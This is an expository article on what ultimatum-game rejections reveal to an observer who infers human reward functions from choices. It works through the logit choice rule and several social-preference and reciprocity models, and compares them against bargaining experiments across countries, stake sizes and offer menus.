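# Inferring human values from choices that reject mutually beneficial offers

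## What a rejected offer tells an observer who infers rewards from choices

Inverse reward inference uses a person's choices to infer their reward function, a numerical score for outcomes that the observer assumes the person is trying to maximize. Econometricians do this to predict how people would respond to a tax or price they have never faced. Machine-learning researchers do it to build systems that pursue what people want without anyone having to write the goal down, and they call it inverse reinforcement learning when the choices are made over time. Bargaining is an awkward case for both groups because people regularly reject offers that would have left both sides with more money than refusal does, and the observer has to decide what such a refusal shows about their values.

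### The ultimatum game

The best-studied refusals come from a two-player experiment called the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum of money, say $10, and offers some of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing, and there is no second round. So whenever an offer leaves something for each player, accepting it gives both a higher material payoff (the money they take home) than rejecting it.

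Suppose that both players care only about their own money. A responder offered $1 is choosing between $1 and nothing, and takes the $1. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest sum allowed and keeps the rest. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that any split can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing plan alone, provided the responder plans to reject any lower offer. But carrying out that plan would cost the responder money, so a responder who cares only about money would back down when the time came to choose. Game theorists usually discard these equilibria for that reason.

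Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 21 proposers with 4 or 10 German marks to divide offered 37 percent on average, and the most common offer was half. When experienced players played the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. The pattern has held in thousands of later experiments. Güth and Kocher report that proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent and responders almost always accept that much, while acceptance falls towards zero quite quickly for offers below 20 percent.

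Rejecting an offer is odder than most departures from self-interest because it leaves both players with nothing, so a concern for their total payoff can't explain it. That concern could explain why someone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperator gives up money but the pair gains overall.

### From choices back to rewards

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys econometric and machine-learning work on inferring rewards. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The researchers inferred these trade-offs, such as how many extra minutes people would travel to avoid a hill, from the routes people took.

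Since no one takes the best-scoring option every time, the observer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the logit choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(k × reward). For two options A and B this comes to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (reward of A − reward of B))).

The number k is the precision. At k = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as k grows, the person almost always picks the better one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the usual range for k as zero and above.

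Rawat and Rust show that the two fields reached this formula by different routes. In the econometric account, the person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best, such as a mood or a private reason. If those hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and average zero for every option, the observer sees logit probabilities, with k equal to one over the scale of the hidden parts. In the machine-learning account, the person actually randomises. Both accounts assume that the unexplained part of behaviour favours no option, and the ultimatum game casts doubt on that assumption. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons between two answers rely on it too. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that such training typically fixes a single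 k for everyone, and so treats departures from the reward function as uniform noise, although people err in systematic directions.

A parameter is identifiable if no two of its values predict the same choices in any data the observer could collect. The logit rule does not make rewards fully identifiable. Doubling every reward and halving k leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the observer must first fix a unit, such as one unit of reward per dollar. Adding 5 to the rewards of both accepting and rejecting also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice. Analysts commonly get round this by assuming a known value for one option. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards, and its predictions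 may fail once circumstances change.

### Ten dollars to split

Take an observer who assumes that a responder's reward is simply the responder's own money. Accepting x dollars scores x and rejecting scores 0, so the logit rule gives

P(accept x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kx)).

For any k of zero or more, exp(−kx) is at most 1, so the denominator is at most 2 and the chance of acceptance is at least one half. The model therefore never predicts that an offer will be rejected more often than accepted. It does correctly predict that people reject small offers more often than large ones, because it makes mistakes more common when they forfeit less.

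*Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) reports acceptance rates that can be used to test the money-only model. In its second study, 306 psychology students at a Californian university each answered 20 online offers, four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1 out of $10, and were told that every offer came from a different earlier participant. They accepted 96, 79, 45, 27 and 20 percent of these offers, respectively. If the model were true, each rate would require k = ln(p / (1 − p)) / x, where p is the acceptance rate. For the $5 offers, k is ln(0.96/0.04)/5, or about 0.64. For the $2 offers, it is ln(0.27/0.73)/2, or about −0.50.

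| Offer | Accepted | k needed for this rate | Money only, best single k (0.20) | Accepting worth x − $2.80, k = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 0.64 | 73% | 91% |
| $4 | 79% | 0.33 | 69% | 78% |
| $3 | 45% | −0.07 | 64% | 55% |
| $2 | 27% | −0.50 | 60% | 30% |
| $1 | 20% | −1.39 | 55% | 13% |

No single value of the precision k fits all five rates. The k that fits the $5 offers predicts that a responder would accept $2 about 78 percent of the time. A negative k doesn't help, because it describes someone who rejects larger offers more often. The maximum-likelihood estimate from all five rates is about 0.20, but it fits badly at both ends, predicting that students would refuse more than a quarter of the even splits and accept more than half of the $1 offers.

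There are reasons to be careful with these rates. Calvillo and Burgeno paid only a random subset of the students, and they point out that people reject hypothetical offers more often than real ones, and small-stakes offers more often than large ones. The format also seems to matter. In their first study, 184 students from the same pool saw just one offer, of $2, and 54 percent accepted it. Taken alone, that rate fits the money-only model with a k of about 0.09, but with that k the model also predicts that people would refuse an even split 39 percent of the time.

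The same failure appears in another data set. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011) found that responders accepted 98 percent of even splits, 45 percent of offers when the proposer kept seven tenths of the pot, 17 percent at eight tenths and 11 percent at nine tenths. If each tenth counts as one unit, the precision needed to match these rates falls from 0.78 for even splits to −2.09 when the proposer keeps nine tenths.

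The students in the 2015 study also responded consistently to repeated offers of the same amount. For the $1 offers, the standard deviation of acceptance rates across students was 0.38. It would have been about 0.20 if every student had accepted each of the four offers with the same probability, and 0.40 if a fifth of the students had accepted every offer and the rest none. The reported mean and standard deviation together imply that at least two thirds of the students refused all four $1 offers. Under the money-only model, a responder does that at most one time in sixteen. This supports Güth and Kocher's view that noise, mistakes or confusion cannot explain the rejections. They observe that if people make mistakes more often when those mistakes cost little, this could explain why lower offers are rejected more often, but not why people so often reject substantial offers that are merely unfair.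 Their argument rules out random error, but the acceptance rates could still reflect a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

A flat penalty for accepting any offer is enough to repair the fit. If the penalty is worth $2.80, accepting x scores x − 2.80 while rejecting still scores 0. With k at about 1.05, the predictions then come within ten percentage points of every observed rate, as the last column of the table shows. On average, something worth nearly three dollars weighs against acceptance in this group, but the five rates don't show what it is. They don't even show whether it makes accepting worse or rejecting better, since a $2.80 penalty for accepting and a $2.80 satisfaction in rejecting produce identical choices. The difference would matter to the responder. Someone who finds a low offer painful to accept can reject it and end up no worse off than if no offer had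 come, while someone who enjoys rejecting is better off for having received it.

### Better off in money, better off in value

Whether a rejected offer was good for both sides depends on what "good" means. If the $2.80 is part of what the responder truly values, then accepting $2 is worth 80 cents less to the responder than rejecting it. Accepting would have made both players richer but left the responder worse off by their own reckoning. A helper who pressed the responder to take the $2 would then be doing harm, but the same helper would be doing a favour if the $2.80 came from a confusion.

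Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, distinguishes the monetary payoffs in an experiment from the players' preferences. The experimenter controls who can do what and how much money follows, but the players' preferences over the possible courses of play may depend on more than money. A person may, for example, decline money that someone else has stolen but welcome the same sum from a legitimate source. The standard prediction rests on several assumptions, including two about the responder, that they prefer a small sum to nothing and that they act on this preference. When experiments contradicted the prediction, many researchers concluded that game theory had been refuted. Weibull replies that the assumption about preferences was never generally true, so the results do not count against the theory of rational play.

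That seems right as a defence of game theory. It is less help to an observer who sees only choices, because a rejection shows only that at least one of the two assumptions is false. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general form of this difficulty. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. In the ultimatum game, for example, a k of −0.50 with a liking for money gives the same choices as a k of +0.50 with a dislike of money, because reversing both signs leaves the choices unchanged. Few people would take either description of the students seriously, but they would be relying on prior knowledge about people, not on the acceptance rates. Armstrong and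 Mindermann also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, since the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The observer needs some assumption about how people reason, or about what they value, that does not come from the data.

Four such assumptions could plausibly explain a rejected offer. The responder may have a distributional preference, and dislike having $2 while someone else has $8, however the division came about. The responder may instead be motivated by reciprocity and want to answer an unkind act. In that case it should matter what else the proposer could have offered, and experiments that Weibull cites suggest that it does. A responder who cares only about money may follow a policy of refusing low offers, because proposers who expect refusal offer more. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests that human responders behave rather as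 though proposers could foresee their replies. Or the rejection may be a mistake, and Calvillo and Burgeno raise the possibility that some students who rejected low offers had not understood the task. The first two assumptions add something besides money to the reward function, while the last two keep money as the only thing the responder values and explain the refusal by how the responder reasons.

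## Models in which rejecting money is the preferred choice

A reward function that favours refusing $2 out of $10 must include something that outweighs the lost $2. One option is a weight λ on the proposer's payoff, which measures how much the responder values a dollar for the proposer relative to a dollar of their own. Accepting then scores 2 + 8λ and rejecting scores 0, so the responder prefers to reject when λ is below −1/4. At that threshold, they would be willing to give up 25 cents to reduce the proposer's payoff by a dollar.

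A fixed λ that low doesn't fit how people behave in other games. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, report that dictators typically give away around 20 percent. Giving requires a positive weight, while refusing an offer requires a negative one, and Fehr and Charness conclude that neither plain altruism nor plain spite can account for both. Most of the models below therefore let the weight vary, in some cases with who is ahead and in others with what the proposer did or seems to be like.

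### A dislike of unequal payoffs

The best-known model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. With two players, a person's score is

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

The envy weight α is the utility a player loses for each dollar they have less than the other player, and the guilt weight β is the utility they lose for each dollar they have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below one and no larger than α. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. With a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They see no reason to set an upper limit on α.

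To find out which offers the responder rejects, let the pot be 1 and the responder's share be s, with s below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s, so it scores s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so there is no gap and the score is 0. The responder therefore rejects when s is less than α(1 − 2s). Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) < α, or

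s < α / (1 + 2α).

Accepting the $2 offer gives a utility of 2 − 6α, so the responder rejects it if α is above 1/3. The smallest acceptable offer rises to 30 percent of the pot when α is 0.75 and to 44 percent when α is 4, but it stays below one half for every α. Guilt doesn't make the responder refuse an offer of more than half the pot either, because accepting a share s then gives a utility of s − β(2s − 1), which is positive for every β below one.

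This is the same condition as before in different notation. For someone who is behind, the formula rearranges to (1 + α) × own − α × other, so λ is −α/(1 + α), which equals −1/4 when α is 1/3. Solving the threshold formula for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s), so the $2.80 break-even point that fitted Calvillo and Burgeno's students corresponds to an α of about 0.64.

An envious responder refuses only if refusing narrows a gap. Fehr and Schmidt consider a market in which several responders see the same offer and the proposer deals with one of those who accept, picked at random. If at least one other responder is going to accept, refusing can't stop the proposer from getting ahead, so even a very envious responder may as well accept. In one such experiment they cite, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth and last round. The model predicts this behaviour even from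 people who mind inequality a great deal, so an observer who saw only that market might mistakenly conclude that responders don't mind it.

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, replace the gap in dollars with relative standing. A person's score depends on their own money and on their share of the total, and for any given amount of money it is highest when the share is equal. Many functions fit that description. A simple one for two players is

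U = a × own − (b/2) × (share − 1/2)².

If the responder rejects, both players get nothing, which the model treats as equal shares, so rejecting scores 0. Accepting $2 out of $10 scores 2a − 0.045b, so the responder rejects if b is more than about 44 times a.

Whether a model measures inequality in dollars or shares matters when the stakes change. An offer of $20 out of $100 is the same share as $2 out of $10 but ten times the money. In the Bolton–Ockenfels example, the penalty stays the same, so b must be more than 444 times a for the responder to refuse. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, both the money and the penalty grow tenfold, so the threshold stays at α/(1 + 2α). Under the logit choice rule with a fixed precision k, a responder with an α above 1/3 is more likely to refuse $20 out of $100 than $2 out of $10, because the difference in scores between refusing and accepting is larger.

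### Why concern for the total or the worst-off cannot produce a refusal

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a formula that includes the two-player Fehr–Schmidt model as a special case. The responder's score is

U = (1 − w) × own + w × other,

where w equals ρ when the responder is ahead and σ when the responder is behind, and falls by a further θ if the proposer has misbehaved. Setting ρ to β and σ to −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's model. Accepting $2 scores 2 + 6w, so the responder rejects if w is below −1/3.

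From 29 games with 467 participants, Charness and Rabin conclude that people care more about raising payoffs, especially those of whoever has least, than about closing gaps. In their notation ρ and σ are then both positive, with ρ larger. They also write this concern out in a form that applies to any number of players:

V = (1 − g) × own + g × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

Here g is the weight on the common good relative to one's own money, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off player's payoff and the total. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the responder accepts $2, the lowest payoff is 2 and the total is 10, so V = 2 + 8g(1 − δ). This is always at least 2, while rejecting gives V = 0.

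The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Accepting a mutually beneficial offer raises the responder's payoff, the lowest payoff and the total, so any weighted sum of the three also rises, provided no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Charness and Rabin also say that preferences of this kind cannot explain refusals in the ultimatum game. If an observer has inferred from someone's gifts that they care about other people, a refusal becomes harder to explain.

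Charness and Rabin's fuller model produces refusals by adding reciprocity. Each player can earn a demerit d for putting less weight on the common good than a decent person should, and others then care less about that player's payoff. A responder whose concern for the proposer falls to zero cares only about their own money and still takes the $2, so a refusal requires a further parameter, f, that makes the responder want to hurt an undeserving player. With all positive concern gone, accepting scores 2 − 8gfd, and the responder refuses if gfd is above 1/4.

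### Answering an unkind offer

In reciprocity models, the weight on the proposer's payoff turns negative because the proposer has been unkind, so the modeller must define unkindness. Matthew Rabin proposed a definition in 1993 for games in which two players each choose a plan without seeing the other's. Applying it to the $2 offer takes several steps.

The responder starts with a belief about what the proposer expected. Suppose the responder thinks the proposer expected them to accept any offer. The proposer then believed they could give the responder anything from $0 to $10. Rabin's fair reference point is the midpoint between the most the responder could have received and the least they could have received without waste. An outcome is wasteful if another choice would have made one player better off without making the other worse off. Here the midpoint is $5. Kindness is the amount the proposer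 intended the responder to get minus the reference point, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible amounts. For the $2 offer, it is (2 − 5)/10, or −0.3.

The responder's kindness towards the proposer works the same way. Once $2 is on the table, the proposer can end up with $8 or nothing, and only the $8 outcome avoids waste, so the reference point is $8. Accepting has a kindness of 0 and rejecting has a kindness of (0 − 8)/8, or −1. Rabin's formula combines the pieces:

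U = own money + (proposer's kindness) × (1 + responder's kindness).

If each dollar is worth X units of reward, accepting scores 2X − 0.3 and rejecting scores −0.3 × (1 − 1), which is zero. The responder therefore rejects if X is below 0.15. The unit matters because kindness is a bounded, pure number, while the money can grow without limit. In this model, large enough stakes always outweigh resentment.

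If everything else stays the same but the responder thinks the proposer expected them to refuse anything under $3, then they also think the proposer offered $2 expecting to leave them with nothing. The reference point is now $6.50, midway between $3 and $10, and the kindness of the offer drops to (0 − 6.5)/10, or −0.65. A responder with an X of 0.2 would accept the $2 under the first belief and reject it under the second.

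Because Rabin's players commit to whole plans, the model suits games played in sequence poorly. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) extended it to such games. Their players update their beliefs after each move and judge kindness afresh each time they have to choose. They also measure kindness in money, without dividing by the range:

U = own money + Y × (responder's kindness) × (proposer's kindness).

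Y is the responder's sensitivity to reciprocity. If the proposer expected acceptance, the offer's kindness is 2 − 5, or −3. The responder's kindness is 0 for accepting and −8 for rejecting. Accepting scores 2 and rejecting scores Y × (−8) × (−3), or 24Y, so the responder rejects if Y is above 1/12. If the proposer expected rejection, the offer's kindness is 0 − 5, or −5. Rejecting then scores 40Y, so the responder rejects if Y is above 1/20.

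A responder with a Y of 0.06 lies between those two cutoffs. They will accept if they think the proposer expected acceptance and reject if they think the proposer expected rejection. Either way, the proposer's expectation is correct. Two people with the same Y could therefore respond to the same offer in opposite ways, and an observer who ignored their beliefs would conclude that they had different values.

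In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) include both intentions and outcomes in their model because, in experiments they cite, people still reciprocated, though weakly, when intentions played no role. They first subtract what the proposer would receive from what the responder would receive. For an offer that gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8, this gap is −6 if the proposer expected acceptance. They then multiply the gap by an intention factor to get the offer's kindness. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have given the responder more without falling behind, and a personal value ε, between 0 and 1, if the proposer could not have given the responder more. Someone with an ε of 0 blames only deliberate unfairness, while someone with an ε of 1 minds the outcome whoever caused it. The responder's score is their own money plus r × kindness × the change they make to the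 proposer's expected payoff, where r is the strength of the motive to reciprocate.

Expectations work in the opposite direction here. If the proposer expected a refusal, they expected both players to get nothing, so there was no gap in payoffs and the offer was not unkind. When the proposer thinks the chance of acceptance is p, the offer's kindness is −6p, and accepting beats rejecting by 2 − 48rp. If r is 1/24 or less, the responder always accepts. If r is higher, the responder would reject if the proposer were sure of acceptance, but would accept if the proposer were sure of rejection. Beliefs are therefore consistent only if the responder accepts with probability 1/(24r), which is half the time when r is 1/12. In this model, that behavior comes from a strong motive and no mistakes, though an observer using the logit rule would probably think the responder was choosing at random.

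David Levine's 1998 model has no measure of kindness. Each person has an altruism coefficient a between −1 and 1, and cares more about people they believe to be altruistic. In the notation used here,

λ = (a + m × a′) / (1 + m),

where a′ is the coefficient the responder believes the proposer has and m, between 0 and 1, says how much that belief counts. Take a responder with an a of 0, who has no ill will towards people in general, and an m of 0.5. Their λ is a′/3, so they reject $2 only if they believe the proposer's coefficient is below −0.75. A low offer leads to refusal because of what it reveals about the person who made it. If the responder had watched the same proposer being generous to someone else, they might accept.

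### The same $2 from different menus

Suppose the experimenter allows the proposer only one or two possible offers. The proposer offers $2, and the responder believes the proposer expected acceptance. In the table, the Fehr–Schmidt column shows the penalty for accepting that offer, and the other columns show its kindness under each definition.

| Menu | Fehr–Schmidt | Rabin | Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger | Falk–Fischbacher |
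|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount, $0 to $10 | 6α | −0.3 | −3 | −6 |
| $2 or $5 | 6α | −0.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| $2 or $8 | 6α | −0.5 | −3 | −6ε |
| $2 only | 6α | 0 | 0 | −6ε |
| $2 or $0 | 6α | +0.5 | +1 | −6ε |

In every row the responder has the same choice between $2 for themselves with $8 for the proposer, and nothing for either. A reward function that takes only final payoffs as inputs gives each of those outcomes one score, so it has to recommend the same reply in every row, however flexible the function is. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* states that purely distributional models predict that the alternatives not chosen "have no effect". Kindness differs between rows because it depends on how the offer compares with what else the proposer could have done. It also depends on the responder's beliefs, as the calculations with an expected refusal showed. A reward function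 for reciprocity therefore needs the proposer's options and the responder's beliefs as inputs, as well as the payoffs.

The reciprocity models also differ in how unkind they rate the same offer. When the only alternative to offering $2 was offering $8, the proposer could have been generous only by ending up with less than the responder. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula rates the $2 offer as twice as unkind in that case as when the alternative was $5, because the responder missed out on more. Rabin's rates it as equally unkind in both cases. Falk and Fischbacher's assigns the proposer little blame, because it distinguishes unwillingness to end up with less from selfishness.

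Experimenters can easily record which options a player had. Charness and Rabin found that none of 36 responders refused 200 units out of 1,000 when the other player had no choice, while 3 of 32 did when that player had passed up an even split, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Beliefs are harder to record, and Fehr and Charness note that they form within the game itself, which makes it difficult to identify a taste for reciprocity from behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter but left them out of their formula, partly because the mathematics of beliefs about beliefs is much harder to apply. That was reasonable for a model meant to cover markets and groups, but it means that estimates of α, the weight on earning less than others, also include any resentment the responders felt.

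### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, ask whether a moral rule could lie behind refusals. The rule comes from Kant's test of acting only on a principle that one could will everyone to follow. To turn it into arithmetic, they ask what a player would earn if the other player used the same plan. Players in their version of the game choose before they know their roles, so a plan consists of an offer to make and a lowest offer to accept. The score is

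In this model, a person prefers to reject money when rejecting gives them higher utility than accepting, where utility is U = (1 − κ) × own − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead) + κ × (own payoff if the other used the same plan).

The parameter κ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the person's degree of morality. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe set β to zero for their main results, and they refer to a positive α as spite.

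Consider someone who would refuse the very offer they would make. If everyone followed that plan, no deal would ever go through, and the last term would be zero. For someone whose own offer is at least as high as their lowest acceptable one, small changes to the acceptance threshold don't affect the last term at all. They compare (1 − κ) × own − α × (amount behind) with zero. If the value of money is simply proportional to its amount, this gives a threshold of

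s = α / (1 − κ + 2α),

which is Fehr and Schmidt's threshold when κ is zero. With a κ of 0.25, the α needed to reject $2 falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe show that, for any κ below 1, responders reject some positive offers if and only if α is positive, so refusals are driven by spite rather than morality. But as long as α is not too large, a higher κ raises the smallest offer they accept, so morality amplifies the effect of spite. They also show that people with a high enough κ never refuse an offer as good as the one they would have made. This matches an earlier finding that responders are more likely to reject offers lower than their own would have been.

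The proofs are sound, but the first two results follow closely from how the formula is built. Envy is the only term that can make accepting a low offer worse than refusing it, so no one refuses without it. The amplification arises because κ reduces the weight on real money but not on envy. If κ reduced both in proportion, the threshold would remain α/(1 + 2α) whatever the person's morality. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also deliberately leave out reciprocity. They establish that this particular moral rule cannot produce refusals by itself, but not that the refusals people actually make come from spite.

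The model is more useful for explaining who refuses. In a 2014 experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, the people most likely to set high thresholds were those who, as dictators, gave away either half the money or none of it. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) likewise cite studies in which people's lowest acceptable offers did not correlate strongly with their generosity in other games. A mixture of motives could produce this pattern. Someone with a high κ and a small positive α gives generously, someone with a low κ and a high α gives nothing, and both refuse low offers.

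Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe reanalysed choices from a laboratory experiment at Tilburg University to see whether such people exist. The experiment included prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In the ultimatum games, the proposer chose between an even split of 100 points and an uneven one, ranging from 60–40 to 85–15, and if the responder refused, each player got 10. The researchers kept 96 of the 136 participants, fitted a model with three types of person, and used the estimates to predict how each type would play the standard games.

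| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted gift as dictator | Predicted lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

The first and third rows look like the two kinds of refuser, but the evidence for the generous kind is weak because its α of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.08 and could well be zero. The predicted thresholds are also far too low. None of the three types would refuse $2 out of $10, and the average predicted threshold across the 96 individuals is about 3 percent of the pot, compared with 33 percent in the 2014 experiment. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the exercise as qualitative. They suggest that people are more generous when they don't know their role, and that games with only two options may provoke fewer refusals. In the Tilburg data,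 81 percent of people accepted even the 85–15 split.

Another likely reason is that the predictions use a logarithm for the value of money. This makes the first few points worth far more than later ones, so a responder gives up a lot by refusing even a tiny offer. Putting the third type's α and κ into the linear formula instead gives a threshold of 20 percent, just enough to refuse the $2. That isn't a fair prediction either, since α and κ were estimated together with a curved value of money. But the difference means that an observer can infer little from an envy weight about which offers someone will refuse without also knowing how that person values small and large sums.

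Other moral rules could favour refusal directly. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman, 2015) modifies the ultimatum game so that a deal can be profitable for the responder and also insulting to their dignity. It compares responders who hold a Hobbesian view of their own worth with those who hold a Kantian one. Suppose that a responder who accepts an insulting $2 loses dignity they value at D dollars. Accepting scores 2 − D, so they refuse if D is above 2, even if they put no weight on the proposer's $8. This loss of dignity has the same form as the flat $2.80 penalty that fitted the students' choices, and the responder doesn't have to want the proposer to have less.

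## What bargaining experiments show about why people reject

Most of the models above can account for a refusal of $2 out of $10, so the refusal alone can't show which model is right. The models differ on what would change the responder's decision. Experimenters have tested these differences by varying the size of the pot, the offers the proposer could choose from, the source of the offer, and how much a refusal hurts the proposer.

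### The record across countries

Researchers have repeated the 1982 German experiment all over the world, and responders refuse low offers nearly everywhere. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues, as reported in Cochard and Flage's *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2023), found that proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and responders refused 16 percent of positive offers. The refusal rate understates how willing people are to refuse low offers, because proposers who fear a refusal seldom make them. In an equilibrium, the proposer would offer the least that the responder would accept, and no one would refuse. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), which summarises data from several meta-analyses, notes that studies across societies consistently fail to find people playing this way.

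In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran an early comparison between countries, in which groups in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo played ten rounds with a new partner each time. By the last round, the most common offer was half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but closer to 40 percent in Jerusalem and Tokyo. Refusals were no more common in the cities with lower offers. If proposers in those cities had merely been greedier, responders should have refused more often, so people there seem to have had a different idea of an acceptable offer.

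Joseph Henrich and colleagues found much wider variation when they took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made the lowest offers, and their responders refused only one of 21. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students* suggests that these responders may have disliked a very unequal outcome even when it favoured them, or may not have wanted to owe someone for a large gift that would be hard to repay.

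The refusals in Papua New Guinea don't fit the Fehr–Schmidt model within the limits Fehr and Schmidt set. A responder who accepts $7 out of $10 scores 7 − 4β, so refusing requires a guilt weight β above 1.75, and Fehr and Schmidt require β to be below 1. The model fits the Machiguenga results more easily, because it allows weights to differ between people, and a population with little envy would accept almost anything. Avner Shaked objects that a theory with this much freedom can fit a wide range of outcomes after the fact. Cooper and Kagel (2009) reply in *Other Regarding Preferences* that this standard is too strict, since no single formula will fit everyone. Even if they are right, an observer who learned people's envy weights in Pittsburgh would have no grounds for using them in the Amazon.

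### Whether larger sums end the refusals

In most laboratory games, a refusal costs the responder only a few dollars, and people might not turn down an insulting offer if it cost them more. Slonim and Roth tested this in the Slovak Republic by multiplying the stakes by 25. According to Cooper and Kagel, responders refused 26 percent of the offers below half at the smallest stakes and 14 percent at the largest. In Indonesia, Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, raised the stakes to as much as three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders were more willing to accept a given percentage of the total when more money was at stake, though proposers hardly changed their offers.

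Ultimatum games with high stakes produce little evidence about low offers, because proposers rarely risk making one when the pot is worth a month's income. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) encouraged low offers by pointing out to proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. The participants lived in Indian villages, and the largest pot was a thousand times the smallest. As the pot grew, the average offer rose in rupees but fell as a share of the total. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when the pot was worth about a month's income, and one of 24 when it was worth about a year's income.

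Andersen and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage when the stakes are high. Their evidence at the highest stakes is limited, since one refusal in 24 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as 21 percent. The refusals at the next level down are just as informative, because even a tenth of that pot was worth about three days' income.

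Two simple models fit these rates poorly. If responders care only about money and make random errors under the logit choice rule, a refusal rate of 26 percent requires the precision k times the offer to equal ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. With 25 times the money, the product would be about 26 and refusals would practically vanish, but in Slovakia they fell by about half. In the linear Fehr–Schmidt model, the threshold for refusing is a fixed share of the pot, so raising the stakes should not reduce the proportion of people who prefer to refuse a given percentage.

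Models in which the urge to refuse doesn't grow in proportion to the pot, such as Rabin's and Bolton and Ockenfels's, correctly predict that people reject a given share less often as the pot grows. Fehr and Schmidt's model could be changed so that envy grows more slowly than the value of money, and Cooper and Kagel see no particular reason why the formula has to stay linear. The observer would then have to learn how envy grows with the stakes as well as how much weight it gets, and would need data from stakes that few experimenters can afford.

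### The same offer from different menus

Changing the stakes alters what both players can gain, so a cleaner test keeps the payoffs of one offer fixed and changes only what the proposer could have offered instead.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, had proposers choose between two splits of 10 points. One split always gave 8 points to the proposer and 2 to the responder (8/2). The other was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0 in three of the games. In the fourth it was also 8/2, so the proposer had no choice. Each of 45 responders played all four games without learning any results in between, and said in advance how they would answer each possible offer (the strategy method).

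In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) repeated the experiment with 50 Australian psychology students. The students thought they were facing human proposers, but a computer made the offers at roughly the rates Falk and colleagues had observed. In a second version, another 45 students learned that a coin flip would decide which of the two splits the proposer offered. The table shows how often responders refused 8/2 in each case.

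| Other split the proposer could offer | Original experiment | Replication | Replication with a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 27% | 42% | 33% |
| 10/0 | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| None | 18% | 14% | 22% |

In the original experiment, responders were about five times as likely to refuse when the proposer had passed over an even split as when the proposer had passed over 10/0. Purely distributional models predict the same rate in every row. An observer who fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to the first game would infer that 44 percent of these people had an envy weight α above 1/3, but would infer only 9 percent for the same people from the third game.

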